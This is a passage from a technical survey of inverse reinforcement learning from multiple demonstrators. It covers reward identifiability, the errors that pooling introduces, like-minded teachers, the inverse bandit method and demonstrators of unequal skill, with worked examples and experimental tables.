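where T₁ and T₂ hold the transition probabilities for that action and I is the identity matrix. The policies are known, and the unknowns are v₁ and v₂, with 2|S| entries between them for |S| states. Stacking the equations for all actions gives a matrix with 2|S| columns, whose blocks are I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂. A rank of 2|S| would determine every unknown. One degree of freedom is always lost, because adding a constant to the reward changes nobody's behaviour. The reward is therefore identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1. In geometric terms, the two families of shaping terms then have only the constants in common.

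The simplest example is a pair of demonstrators in one environment, one of whom has a discount factor of 0 and so ignores the future. This person's choices reveal the differences in immediate reward between the actions in each state. The other person looks ahead, so subtracting these differences from their preferences leaves the differences in the expected value of the next state. If the actions lead to sufficiently different states, these remaining differences determine the value of every state up to a constant, and the rest of the reward follows from those values.

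With two different discount factors in one environment, the precise requirement for identifying the reward is that actions can influence the expected value of every quantity that varies between states. Rain does not meet this requirement. A walker may love or hate it, but no route changes the weather, so the walker's choice of route doesn't reveal the preference. Rolland and colleagues call such a variable exogenous and prove that it prevents identification with any number of demonstrators, even if the weather differs between their environments, because adding any function of the weather to the reward leaves all behaviour unchanged.

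They tested these results in simulation.

| Environment | What differed between demonstrators | Rank of the matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random transitions, 18 states | Transition probabilities | 35 of the 35 needed, in all 100 runs | Identified up to a constant |
| Grid, 100 states | Share of random moves (40% or 20%), or discount factor | Condition met | Recovered up to a constant |
| Grid with random wind, 400 states | Distribution of the wind | Condition never met | Not identified |
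| Firm choosing its investment, 400 states | Size of productivity shocks | 552 of the 799 needed | Not identified |
| Same firm, reward built from three known features | Size of productivity shocks | 803 of the 803 needed | Identified exactly |

The last row shows how much restricting the form of the reward can help. The three features were the firm's sales, remaining capital and investment. No combination of them is constant, so even the reward's additive constant is identifiable.

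A learner can sometimes plan for a new environment without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two demonstrators yields an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if observing a demonstrator there would not narrow the set of compatible rewards further. In the windy grid, four demonstrators with different winds were enough to plan for new wind distributions, and a fifth added nothing. They conjecture that the number four is related to how many directions the wind can take. In the investment example, demonstrations with shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 were enough to predict behaviour with shocks of size 0.6. The remaining ambiguity in these cases is about how the agent feels about the wind or the economy itself, which doesn't affect any decision.

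These experiments test the theory under its own assumptions. The demonstrators were simulated, shared a single reward and followed the maximum entropy model, and the learner knew their policies. Even small errors can change the rank of a matrix, so when the transition probabilities are estimated, the condition must hold with some margin, which Rolland and colleagues calculate.

The method requires π₁ to be matched with T₁ and γ₁, and π₂ with T₂ and γ₂. Pooling the demonstrations loses this matching and leaves only one average policy, which brings back one free value per state. The trajectories could be labeled by something other than who produced them. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a single demonstrator who adapts to a changing environment would work equally well, but each trajectory must still be labeled with the conditions it belongs to.

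### When nobody knows how far ahead people plan

Knowing who produced each trajectory may not be enough to recover the reward if the discount factors are unknown. Suppose two people each choose between a treat worth 1 now and a treat worth 2 one step later. The impatient one has a discount factor of 0.2 and the patient one has 0.9. With λ = 1, the impatient person takes the immediate treat 65% of the time and the patient one 31%, so the average in an equal pool is 48%. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 for everybody, and fixes the immediate treat at 1, concludes that the later treat is worth 1.21, although both people value it at 2.

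With separate data and the correct discount factors, either person's choices would give the right answer. If the data are separate but the discount factors are unknown, the choices show only that the later treat is worth 0.4 to one person and 1.8 to the other after discounting. A value of 2 with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 fits those choices as well as a value of 4 with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.45.

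In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study demonstrators who share a reward that depends only on the state but who have different, unknown discount factors. For any guess at those factors, they give a rank condition that determines whether exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduces everyone's policy or none does. That reward can still be wrong, so a unique solution is not evidence that the guess was right.

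In the first domain Yao and colleagues tested, the demonstrators traded the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. With two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that reproduced both policies, and about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. With three demonstrators, a reward could reproduce all the policies only under the true discount factors, and the same was true in two other small domains. Each additional demonstrator adds an equation for every state-action pair but only one unknown per state, plus a discount factor, so wrong guesses of the discount factors soon make the equations inconsistent.

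Actual algorithms achieve less than this. Yao and colleagues found that maximising the likelihood over the reward and the discount factors together can fail to reproduce the demonstrators' policies. One of their two algorithms, based on linear programming, learned discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1 in the first domain, which are in the right order but inaccurate. The other algorithm matches feature expectations only within a tolerance, so it accepts more rewards than the theory allows. More demonstrators do help in this setting, provided they share a reward and the learner keeps their data separate.

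### One person in many tasks

Amin and colleagues vary the tasks instead of the people. The same person demonstrates every task, and the learner knows each task's environment and the reward it adds to the person's own. If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the person's reward by binary search. In every state except a reference state, the person can either stay forever or move to the reference state, which has a reward of 0. Staying is worthwhile only if the person's reward for the state plus the task's reward is at least 0. The learner sets the task's reward to minus the midpoint of the range in which the person's reward could lie, and the person's choice shows which half contains it.

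Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so the number of demonstrations needed grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to estimate all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

In a second version of the problem, the robot cannot choose its tasks, as in ordinary use. It proposes a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates only if the proposal falls short of optimal by more than ε. The robot makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown reward values, and some sequences of tasks force at least on the order of d log(1/ε). The robot may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps returning, it can copy one demonstration, and the remaining ambiguity does no harm until a new kind of task arrives.

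The guarantees depend on every demonstration coming from the same person. Suppose one person values a state at −0.5 and another at 0.5. If the first person gives the first demonstration and the second gives all the rest, the search rules out every value above 0 and then converges to 0, which is neither person's value.

### Choosing one reward for a new environment

Often the learner must act in a new environment with one dataset and an ambiguous reward. Lazzati and Metelli divide the existing methods for this into three groups. The first uses any reward that fits the data, with no guarantee that it is the right one. The second picks the policy whose worst loss over all fitting rewards is smallest, which can be overly cautious and hard to compute. The third minimises the average loss over those rewards.

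A policy's loss under a given reward is the best possible return minus the policy's own return. The best possible return doesn't depend on which policy the learner chooses, and the policy's own return is linear in the reward. Minimising the average loss over the feasible set therefore amounts to planning with the set's average reward, or centroid.

Ben's trips along the pavement fit every grass weight below −1.71. The learner has to set a lower limit to average these weights, and Ben's behaviour doesn't show where that limit should be. The choice can change what the robot does when the top row is closed. If the limit is −10 and all weights in the range count equally, their average is −5.86, and a robot that plans with this weight crosses the grass. If the limit is −20, the average is −10.86 and the robot stays at home.

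A common choice gives equal weight to all rewards whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli show that this rule favours some policies before any data arrives, because the rewards that make one policy optimal can take up more of that range than those that make another optimal. They replace it with regions in which every policy gets the same volume, and derive formulas for the centroids. Their method makes good use of one demonstrator's ambiguous data, but it cannot correct the error that pooling introduces. For Ana and Ben, with the goal weight fixed at 1, only one reward is left to average, and its grass weight is −1.71.

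Shehab and colleagues prefer the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations. When the reward may change over time, their algorithm finds an explanation with the fewest changes. This helps when the true reward is stable, but a simple reward fitted to pooled demonstrations may still not describe any of the people who gave them.

Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward of one action in each state. In Rust's study of bus engines, as Kang explains, the known reward is the cost of replacing the engine. The free function v then follows from the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Kang calls the assumption a normalization, not a restriction, which is right as long as the reward only has to reproduce behaviour in the original environment. In a new environment, a wrong value can make the reward predict the wrong behaviour. For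 example, setting Ana's reward for walking off the grass to zero, with correct values elsewhere, selects the shaped reward that gives no penalty for being blown onto the grass.

Adversarial IRL tries to learn from the data how to separate the reward from the shaping term. Kang shows that ideal training recovers only log π, which is already known from the demonstrators' choice frequencies. Extracting a reward from log π requires a reward that depends only on the state, deterministic transitions, and enough connections between the states.

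Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a normalisation and study the estimation error that remains. The usual procedure estimates the reward from demonstrations in a source environment and then plans with it in a target environment, so errors in the first step pass directly into the second. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, so the source estimate depends on how it will be used in the target. Small errors in solving the source equations then have effects only of the order of their square, though sampling error from both environments remains. Experiments in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this analysis. With unlimited data the two procedures give the same answer, so solving the environments together cannot correct a wrong normalisation or separate the rewards of several people.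 The method also assumes that the source behaviour is optimal, in the maximum entropy sense, for the single reward being transferred.

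## If everyone shares roughly the same aims, is the pooled answer good?

Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, study demonstrators who agree only roughly. There is a common reward with weights w*, and person i has the weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where the deviations ηᵢ are independent across people and follow a single distribution. Everyone acts in the same environment and behaves optimally for their own weights. The learner sees one trajectory from each person and wants a policy with a high return under w*.

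Noothigattu and colleagues motivate the model with Rawls's comparison of morality to grammar. Speakers of a language share its rules but break them when distracted or forgetful, and moral behaviour may depart from shared principles in the same way. This comparison treats the deviations as errors, but they could also be real differences in taste. If the deviations average to zero, the mean of many people's weights approaches w*, so the best policy under w* also maximises the sum of everyone's own rewards.

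### Matching the average demonstrator

The benchmark is the uniform mixture of the demonstrators' policies, whose feature expectations are the average of each person's. The pooled trajectories estimate this average, and both Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and maximum entropy IRL match it. Because the reward is linear in the features, the learned policy has nearly the same return as the mixture under the reward weights w*, even though neither algorithm is given w*.

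Three errors can separate the returns. The algorithm may match the totals imperfectly, chance may make the observed trajectories unrepresentative, and each trajectory stops after L steps. Noothigattu and colleagues allow ε/3 for each. They assume that w* has length at most 1 and that each of the d features lies between −1 and 1. The returns then differ by at most ε, except with probability p, if

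n ≥ 72 d ln(2/p) / (ε²(1 − γ)²) and L ≥ ln(3√d / ((1 − γ)ε)) / ln(1/γ).

For 10 features, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, the numerator of the first expression is 72 × 10 × 3.69 ≈ 2,656 and the denominator is 0.0001. The result is about 26.6 million demonstrators, each observed for 66 steps.

That many demonstrators are enough, but usually far fewer will do. The bound allows for trajectories whose returns differ from their expected value by up to 63 units. If returns typically vary by about 1 unit, a normal approximation suggests that roughly 3,500 trajectories give the same accuracy. The chosen accuracy is also strict, since the largest possible return here is 31.6. With ε = 1, the bound falls to 266,000 people. Noothigattu and colleagues mention a system for ethical dilemmas that learned from 1.3 million people, which would guarantee an accuracy of ε = 0.45 in this example.

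The bound accounts for randomness in the trajectories, not for disagreement between people. If the environment has no randomness and everyone starts in the same place, a person's trajectory gives their feature totals exactly, apart from the cut-off, and the requirement on n disappears. The result also holds whatever weights each person has, so it would apply to a pool of Abbeel and Ng's "nice" and "nasty" drivers. It guarantees only that the learner does about as well as the demonstrators do on average, which may be poorly.

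Noothigattu and colleagues compared the learner's return with the mixture's in two ten-by-ten grid worlds, with only 50 demonstrators each observed for 30 steps. One was a sailing task in which each cell had ten random features. In the other, a walker fetched a bottle of milk while trying to soothe crying babies and avoid disturbing quiet ones. The two returns were almost identical in both tasks. For the sailing task, with ten features and a discount factor of 0.95, the theorem's bound on the difference between the returns is about 146 when w* has length 1, but no two policies could then differ by more than 126. So the theorem gives no guarantee with so few people, and the returns were close because the tasks are much easier than the worst case.

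### A loss that more people do not remove

To see how good the mixture is, write μ* for the feature expectations of the best policy under w* and μᵢ for those of person i. The person's loss is

w* · (μ* − μᵢ) = wᵢ · (μ* − μᵢ) + ηᵢ · (μᵢ − μ*) ≤ ηᵢ · (μᵢ − μ*).

The inequality holds because person i's policy is optimal for wᵢ, so the first term on the right cannot be positive. The remaining term is at most the length of ηᵢ times the distance between μᵢ and μ*, and that distance is at most 2√d / (1 − γ). If each weight deviates with standard deviation σ around zero, the average length of ηᵢ is at most σ√d. The mixture's expected loss is therefore at most

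2dσ / (1 − γ).

Noothigattu and colleagues give the same order, dσ, for Gaussian deviations. Their general theorem assumes that the squared deviations are sub-exponential, which limits how often extreme values occur, and adds terms that depend on this limit. For the expected loss, finite variance is enough and these terms are unnecessary, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

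The bound is useful only when the deviations are small. No two policies can differ in return by more than 2√d / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if σ is below 1/√d. With ten features this limit is 0.32, which is also the size of each weight when w* has length 1 and all its weights are equal in size. If γ is also 0.9, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only when σ is 0.005 or less.

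Small deviations can add up when there are many features, so the factor d is not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose w* gives the first feature a weight of 1 and 100 other features a weight of 0. One action has a value of 0.5 on the first feature. For every subset of the other 100, there is also an action with a value of 1 on each feature in the subset and 0 on the rest. With σ = 0.02, a typical person gives about half of the 100 features a positive weight, averaging 0.016. The action that combines exactly those features is worth about 0.8 to this person, compared with about 0.5 for the first action. More than 99% of people therefore choose an action that is worth nothing under w*. This adapts an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, who give the first action a feature value of dσ/2. That is slightly too high when d is large, because the rival action is worth only about 0.4dσ to a typical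 person.

Adding more people does not reduce the mixture's expected loss. Nobody does better than the optimum under w*, so one person's loss in return cannot be offset by another's gain, even though positive and negative deviations in the weights can cancel.

Suppose the common weight on grass is −1, individual weights vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone values the goal at 1. About 24% of walkers then have a grass weight below −1.71 and take the pavement, which loses 0.639 under the common reward. The mixture therefore loses 0.15 per trip on average, regardless of the pool's size. Doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced the mixture's return from 14.27 to 9.84 in the sailing task and from 3.93 to 0.39 in the milk task.

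A robot that plans with the recovered reward can do better than the mixture. In the grass example, maximum entropy IRL restricted to the two routes recovers a grass weight of −0.42, which is wrong, but the robot crosses every time and loses nothing. It does well because most walkers chose the better route, and the model does not guarantee that they will.

### Can any algorithm beat the mixture?

Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can do better than the pooled demonstrations in the worst case, even with unlimited data. They had tried hard to prove the opposite. Their counterexample has one state, three actions and six features, arranged here in pairs.

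| Action | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.14, 1 | 1, −1.14 |
| B | 1, −1.14 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.14, 1 |
| C | −1.14, 1 | 1, −1.14 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Suppose the common reward gives a weight of 0.545 to both features of pair 1 and zero weight to all other features. Action A is then best, earning 0.545 per step, while B and C each earn −0.07. Now suppose people's weights on pair 1 vary with a standard deviation of 1. Those who lean far enough towards the first feature prefer B, and those who lean far enough towards the second prefer C. Each of the three actions is then best for a third of the people.

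If the common reward uses pair 2 instead, B is best, and if it uses pair 3, C is best. In both cases the same calculation gives each action a third. An algorithm given these equal shares must pick A, B and C with some fixed probabilities, at least one of which is a third or less. If that action is the best one, the algorithm does no better than the mixture, which earns 0.13 per step.

However, the proof has a gap because it treats everyone's weights on the ignored features as exactly zero, while in the model those weights deviate too. If the deviations are Gaussian and the same size on all six features, A is best for about 40% of people when the common reward uses pair 1, and B and C are best for about 30% each, so the most popular action reveals the best one.

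This gap cannot be closed by choosing different numbers or a more complicated environment. Suppose two sets of common weights, w_a and w_b, produce the same distribution of behaviour. Imagine changing the common weights from w_a to w_b while each person keeps their own deviation. A person's old policy was optimal for their old weights and their new policy is optimal for their new weights. Combining these facts gives

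(w_b − w_a) · (μ_new − μ_old) ≥ 0.

Economists call this the law of demand, and Allen (2019), in *Injectivity and the Law of Demand*, points out that it still holds after averaging over people. Here the average is zero because the two distributions of behaviour are the same. No individual's value is negative, so each must be zero, which happens only if the person's two policies were equally good for them. When deviations follow a continuous distribution, such ties between policies with different feature expectations have probability zero. So the change did not alter anyone's feature expectations.

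But someone with a tiny deviation behaves optimally for the common reward. If the noise distribution allows such people, as a Gaussian does, their behaviour must be optimal under both w_a and w_b. The best policy is then identifiable, so the theorem is false as stated, because it is meant to hold for every continuous distribution. In economics, *Yogurts Choose Consumers?* (2021) shows a related result for single choices, that choice shares uniquely determine average utilities when the differences between the options' random terms have a density that is positive everywhere.

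The counterexample does work if people deviate only on the features that the common reward uses. The noise then depends on which reward is true, and the learner isn't told which features people disagree about. In that case, even unlimited data would leave A, B and C equally plausible. The learner can identify the best policy only if it has enough information about how people deviate.

### The inverse bandit method

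Noothigattu and colleagues also give a method for finding the best action in multi-armed bandits, which are problems with one state. Each action is an arm with known features xⱼ. Person i picks the arm with the highest wᵢ · xⱼ, and the learner observes only the share of people who picked each arm, Q̃. The deviations of wᵢ from the shared weights are Gaussian and independent across people and features.

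For any candidate weights w, the model predicts the shares Q(w). The method looks for weights whose predicted shares match the observed ones by minimising

−Σₖ Q̃ₖ log Q(w)ₖ.

This is smallest when Q(w) = Q̃, if any weights achieve that. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if the differences between each arm's features and those of the others are linearly independent, the objective is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With m arms, this condition requires at least m − 1 features. It is stronger than convexity alone requires, because the weights that make an arm best form a convex set, and by a theorem of Prékopa, the probability that Gaussian noise around w lands in a convex set is log-concave in w for any number of features.

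The method tests whether the data identify the best arm. The learner first finds weights that match the shares, and the arm that is best under those weights. It then solves the problem again for each other arm, with the added constraint that this arm must beat the first one. If any solution still matches the shares, the data are not enough to determine which arm is best. With a finite sample, the learner has to decide how close a match must be to count.

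The experiments used three arms with features (1, 1), (2, −δ) and (−δ, 2), and common weights of (1, 1). Arm 1 is always best, because its reward is 2 and the reward of each other arm is 2 − δ. But when δ is small, slight deviations from the common weights are enough to make people prefer arm 2 or 3. Noothigattu and colleagues chose this difficult case because the most popular arm is usually the best in randomly generated problems.

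The table gives the shares that the model implies for σ = 1, and what maximum entropy IRL does with them.

| δ | Share choosing arm 1 | Recovered weight on each feature | Mixture's reward | Reward when planning with the recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | −21.5 | 1.91 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 22% | −1.1 | 1.61 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 49% | +0.32 | 0.97 | 2 |

In the first two rows, maximum entropy IRL recovers negative weights for features that people value on average. Its randomised policy still matches the mixture, as the theorem guarantees, but a robot that picks the best arm under the recovered reward does worse than the mixture. This can happen because the guarantee covers only the return of the matching policy, not the recovered weights or plans made with them.

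The inverse bandit method can succeed with the same shares because it uses a different explanation for them. When δ = 0.5, arm 1 would be best for only 6% of people if the common weights were zero, and for less than 1% if they were (−1, −1). Its 22% share is therefore evidence that the common weights are positive, even though arm 1 is the least popular.

Noothigattu and colleagues compared the inverse bandit method with picking the most common arm, simulating 500 people and repeating each setting 1,000 times. With σ = 1, the most common arm was almost always wrong for small δ and almost always right for large δ, with the change occurring near δ = 1 (the exact tie in the model is at about 0.9). The inverse bandit method found arm 1 in 100% of runs even when δ was well below 1. It failed only when δ was very close to 0, where small sampling errors in the shares can change which arm appears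 best.

With δ fixed at 1 and the noise increasing, the most common arm stopped being reliable at about σ = 1, while the inverse bandit method kept working well beyond that. It failed once the deviations were very large, because different common weights then predict almost the same shares. Increasing the number of people from 250 to 1,000 helped at high noise levels.

### Larger problems

Each predicted share is a Gaussian probability in m − 1 dimensions, which takes a lot of computation when there are many arms. *Scalable Inversion of Contests with Correlated Performances, Including Softmax and Multinomial Probit* (Cotton, 2026) solves a closely related problem, recovering the average attractiveness of each alternative from its choice probability. Cotton assumes a known covariance with a simple structure, such as a few random factors that affect many alternatives. With one shared factor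 and a million alternatives, the calculation took about 20 minutes on a laptop.

Extending the method to many states is harder. Noothigattu and colleagues considered an algorithm by Syed and Schapire that can outperform a demonstrator. But it requires knowing whether each weight is positive or negative, and like-minded people may disagree even about that.

The identifiability argument suggests another approach, which is to choose the weights w that minimise S(w) − w · f̄. Here f̄ is the pooled feature average, and S(w) is the average, over the possible deviations η, of the best return available to a person with weights w + η. S is convex, and its slope is the population's average feature expectations. For single choices this is the Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem, which *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) states in terms of choice probabilities. With unlimited data, the minimising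 weights have the same best policy as w*, as long as the noise distribution is known and includes small deviations.

So the feature average that standard algorithms already match can contain enough information to outperform the mixture. Using that information would require planning for many sampled rewards at each step of the search. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) uses the same convex relationship to develop estimators for single choices.

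### How much depends on the assumptions?

The inverse bandit method depends heavily on the form of the noise. A wrong value of σ does little harm, since it only rescales the recovered weights and leaves the best arm unchanged, but wrongly assuming that people's deviations on the two features are independent can lead the method to choose the worst arm. Suppose some people care more than others about everything, so that these deviations are strongly correlated. At some correlation between 0.9 and 1, the shares for δ = 0.5 also fit common weights of (−0.5, −0.5), under which arm 1 is the worst, but a learner that assumes independence would still choose it.

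*A Distributionally Robust Random Utility Model* (2023) identifies average utilities without assuming a known noise distribution. Such a method needs a different assumption instead, because the two readings of the same shares show that the shares alone do not determine the answer.

The bound on the mixture's loss needs weaker assumptions. It doesn't require independence between features or people, and it still applies if deviations are not centred on zero, provided that σ² stands for their average squared size. But adding more people does not remove a bias that everyone shares. If all the walkers overestimate how much others mind footprints on the grass, their demonstrations look the same as those of people who correctly value untouched grass more highly. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their ethics statement, where they warn against learning from people whose values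 do not centre on a reasonable moral system.

They defend the linear reward by noting that the features can be as rich as all but the last layer of a neural network. But the learner still has to know these features, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of features. With 1,000 features instead of 10, the earlier calculation would require 2.7 billion demonstrators. Leaving features out can also cause error. If the missing part of the reward can be as large as 0.01 per step in either direction, two policies with identical feature expectations can differ in return by 0.2 when γ = 0.9, which is twice the error that the 27 million demonstrators were meant to guarantee.

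The model also assumes that everyone acts optimally for their own reward, so it excludes people who make mistakes or who choose demonstrations to influence the learner. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, argue that standard imitation algorithms treat demonstrations of mixed quality as homogeneous and so learn the weaker demonstrators' faults.

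## What if the demonstrators want the same thing but differ in skill?

Experienced and novice drivers may both want to arrive quickly and safely, but the novices miss turnings and choose slow roads. An algorithm that could separate their mistakes from their aims would recover the shared reward, and a robot that planned with it could outperform most of the demonstrators. Maximum entropy IRL does not separate the two. Researchers have tried modelling each person's errors, ranking the demonstrators, and replacing the likelihood with limits on how badly each person performed.

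### Why common mistakes earn high rewards

In a single choice where each option has its own reward, maximum entropy IRL ranks the options by how often people choose them. Suppose option A is best for everyone but only 40% choose it. If the other 60% spread their mistakes evenly over ten options, each gets 6% and A still ranks first. If they all make the same mistake, the wrong option gets 60% and ranks first.

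The same thing can happen in the grid. Suppose every walker has Ana's grass weight of −1, but 70% always take the pavement because they have not noticed that they can cross the grass. The others cross on 65% of their trips, so about 20% of all trips cross. With the goal weight fixed at 1, the recovered grass weight is −3.28, and a robot that plans with that weight keeps to the pavement.

Giving weak demonstrators less influence helps only up to a point. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) consider one demonstrator who nearly always picks the better of two actions and others who always pick the worse one. The model assigns each person a fixed precision, a number that sets how reliably it assumes they choose the action with the higher reward. Lowering the bad demonstrators' precision reduces each one's influence, but Kim and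 colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive precisions, enough bad demonstrators will still make the worse action look better.

### Estimating each person's expertise

The method of Beliaev and Pedarsani, called IRLEED, estimates people's errors together with the reward. Person i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the shared true reward and εᵢ is that person's bias in judging it. They follow the usual maximum entropy choice rule,

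πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)),

but with Qᵢ computed from the biased reward and a separate precision βᵢ for each person. A driver who overrates side streets has a bias, while one who misses turnings at random has low precision.

IRLEED looks for the θ, εᵢ and βᵢ that make everyone's trajectories most likely, and it needs to know who produced each trajectory. Let gᵢ be the average feature totals in person i's trajectories minus the totals that the model predicts for that person. The slopes of the log-likelihood are then

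- for the shared reward θ: Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ
- for the bias εᵢ: βᵢ gᵢ
- for the precision βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ) · gᵢ.

In each round, the algorithm computes every person's policy under the current estimates, calculates the feature totals that policy would produce, and moves the parameters along these slopes. People with high precision have more influence on θ. A person's precision falls when their modeled policy has a higher total reward than their demonstrations, as measured by their own biased reward. With every bias at 0 and every precision at 1, the method reduces to ordinary pooled IRL.

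The likelihood depends only on the sum θ + εᵢ for each demonstrator, so it cannot alone separate the shared reward θ from the individual biases εᵢ. Subtracting any vector from θ and adding it to every εᵢ leaves the fit unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true weights are not the only solution, and that a fit could have θ equal to zero and attribute each person's behaviour entirely to their own bias. Their neural-network version therefore penalises large biases.

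In the linear model with fixed precisions, a slight penalty on the squared biases makes the estimate of θ equal the mean of the weights people seem to act on. If four walkers act on grass weights of −1, −3, −3 and −3, the estimate is −2.5, which is poor if the true weight is −1 and three of them share a misconception.

The order of the updates matters too. In their grid-world experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani let θ converge before updating the biases and precisions, and ran this cycle twice. If the biases had also converged, every gᵢ would have been zero and θ would have stopped changing.

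These experiments used five simulated demonstrators with 40 trajectories each, in 121 combinations of bias and precision. IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from pooled maximum entropy IRL. The improvement was greatest when the demonstrators had large biases and high precision, and so made the same mistakes consistently. In one example, the demonstrators went to one of three rewarding corners too often. Pooled IRL overvalued that corner, and IRLEED removed the error.

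Beliaev and Pedarsani also tested IRLEED on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft-landing game, with three demonstrators and 30 runs per setting. They compared it with IQ-Learn, which treats all demonstrators as one expert, and with ILEED, an earlier method that estimates precision but not bias and ignores how actions affect later states. The scores below come from learning on recorded data only, and a score of 1 equals the best demonstrator's return.

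| Precision | Bias | Best demonstrator's return | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 171 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Low | No | 213 | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| High | Yes | 166 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| High | No | 277 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator whenever the demonstrators had flaws, and lost almost no return when they had none. But its return of about 229, which was 1.34 times the best flawed demonstrator's 171, was still well below the 277 that the best unflawed demonstrator earned.

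A further test combined recordings of a trained agent playing two Atari games with recordings of skilled human players. IRLEED scored on average 17% higher than IQ-Learn, with 910 against 755 in Space Invaders and 9,336 against 8,182 in Qbert. In Space Invaders, however, both methods scored much lower than the players they learned from, as the agent's demonstrations averaged 1,285 and the humans' averaged 1,801. The human recordings also had different colours and frame rates from the simulator, so this experiment tests the effect of mismatched data more than differences in skill.

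Most of this evidence concerns policies. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered reward only in the grid worlds, and they give no guarantee that it is better than the reward from pooled IRL.

### Ranking the demonstrators

An older idea is to tell the learner how the demonstrators rank in skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019, written in 2011), Castro, Li and Zhang point out that an expert's behaviour can hide important parts of the reward. If an expert driver always takes the best of three roads, their choice doesn't show whether the other two are equally bad or one is far worse. Drivers who take the other roads can reveal the difference if the learner knows how good those drivers are.

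Castro and colleagues sort demonstrators into ranks and look for reward weights that give higher-ranked demonstrators higher returns, with the widest possible margins between ranks. They applied this to taxis in Hangzhou, ranking drivers higher if they spent less of the day without a passenger. Under the recovered reward, the airport had a high value, although the top drivers did not go there especially often. Castro and colleagues judged the results by whether they seemed sensible and did not test whether drivers who followed them would find more passengers.

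*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applied ranking to Atari games with a method called T-REX. The method fits a reward function under which the higher-ranked of two trajectories probably has the higher total reward. Policies trained on that function clearly outperformed the demonstrators, and T-REX tolerated modest errors in the ranking.

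Rankings are less useful when people are equally good overall but skilled at different things. They can also mislead when comparisons are missing. Kim and colleagues construct a case in which every comparison is correct but the T-REX objective puts all the reward on the wrong action. Two mediocre demonstrators and one excellent one each beat a bad one, but no comparison pairs the excellent demonstrator with a mediocre one. Adding one such comparison makes the right action score highest.

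### Limiting how badly each person did

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) work with the feasible reward set instead of a likelihood. They assume one optimal expert and several weaker ones, and the learner knows an upper limit ξᵢ on how far each weaker expert's return falls below the optimal expert's. A reward is feasible if the optimal expert's policy is optimal under it and each weaker expert's shortfall is within its limit.

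In the paper's simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ in a state and a weaker expert takes A₂, and neither action affects what happens later. The optimal expert's choice shows only that A₁ is worth at least as much as A₂. From the weaker expert's choice, we also learn that A₁ is worth at most ξ more than A₂.

The same reasoning works in the grid. Ana's trip across the grass fits every grass weight from −1.71 to 0. Suppose a second walker with the same aims takes the pavement, and this route is known to be at most 0.7 worse than the best one. The pavement is 0.9w + 1.539 worse than the grass when the grass weight is w, so w can be at most −0.93. This narrows the range to between −1.71 and −0.93, which still contains the true weight of −1. Treating both walkers as optimal would have left −1.71 as the only possible weight.

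A weaker expert is most informative when they act differently from the optimal expert but perform almost as well. For each action the optimal expert never takes, Poiani and colleagues define a loss equal to the long-run value given up by taking it. The limit on a weaker expert's shortfall caps the total discounted loss from such actions along that expert's own path. This limit adds no information if the weaker expert follows the optimal expert's policy, or if the limit is larger than any possible shortfall.

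Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set requires at least as much data as with one expert, and can require much more when weaker experts take some of their actions only rarely. Their analysis assumes the learner can query every expert's action in any state, which recorded demonstrations do not allow.

### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues remove the optimal expert. Each demonstrator k has an occupancy measure ρₖ and a declared suboptimality level εₖ, an upper limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. The rewards of all state-action pairs are non-negative and add up to 1, which gives the levels a fixed scale. The feasible rewards r are those for which some list of state values v satisfies

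v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state s and action a,

(1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] − r · ρₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

The first condition makes v(s) at least as large as the best return available from s, so (1 − γ)E[v(s₀)] is at least as large as r · ρ for any policy. The second condition ensures that demonstrator k falls short of this value by at most εₖ. All the conditions are linear in r and v, so a standard linear programming solver can handle them.

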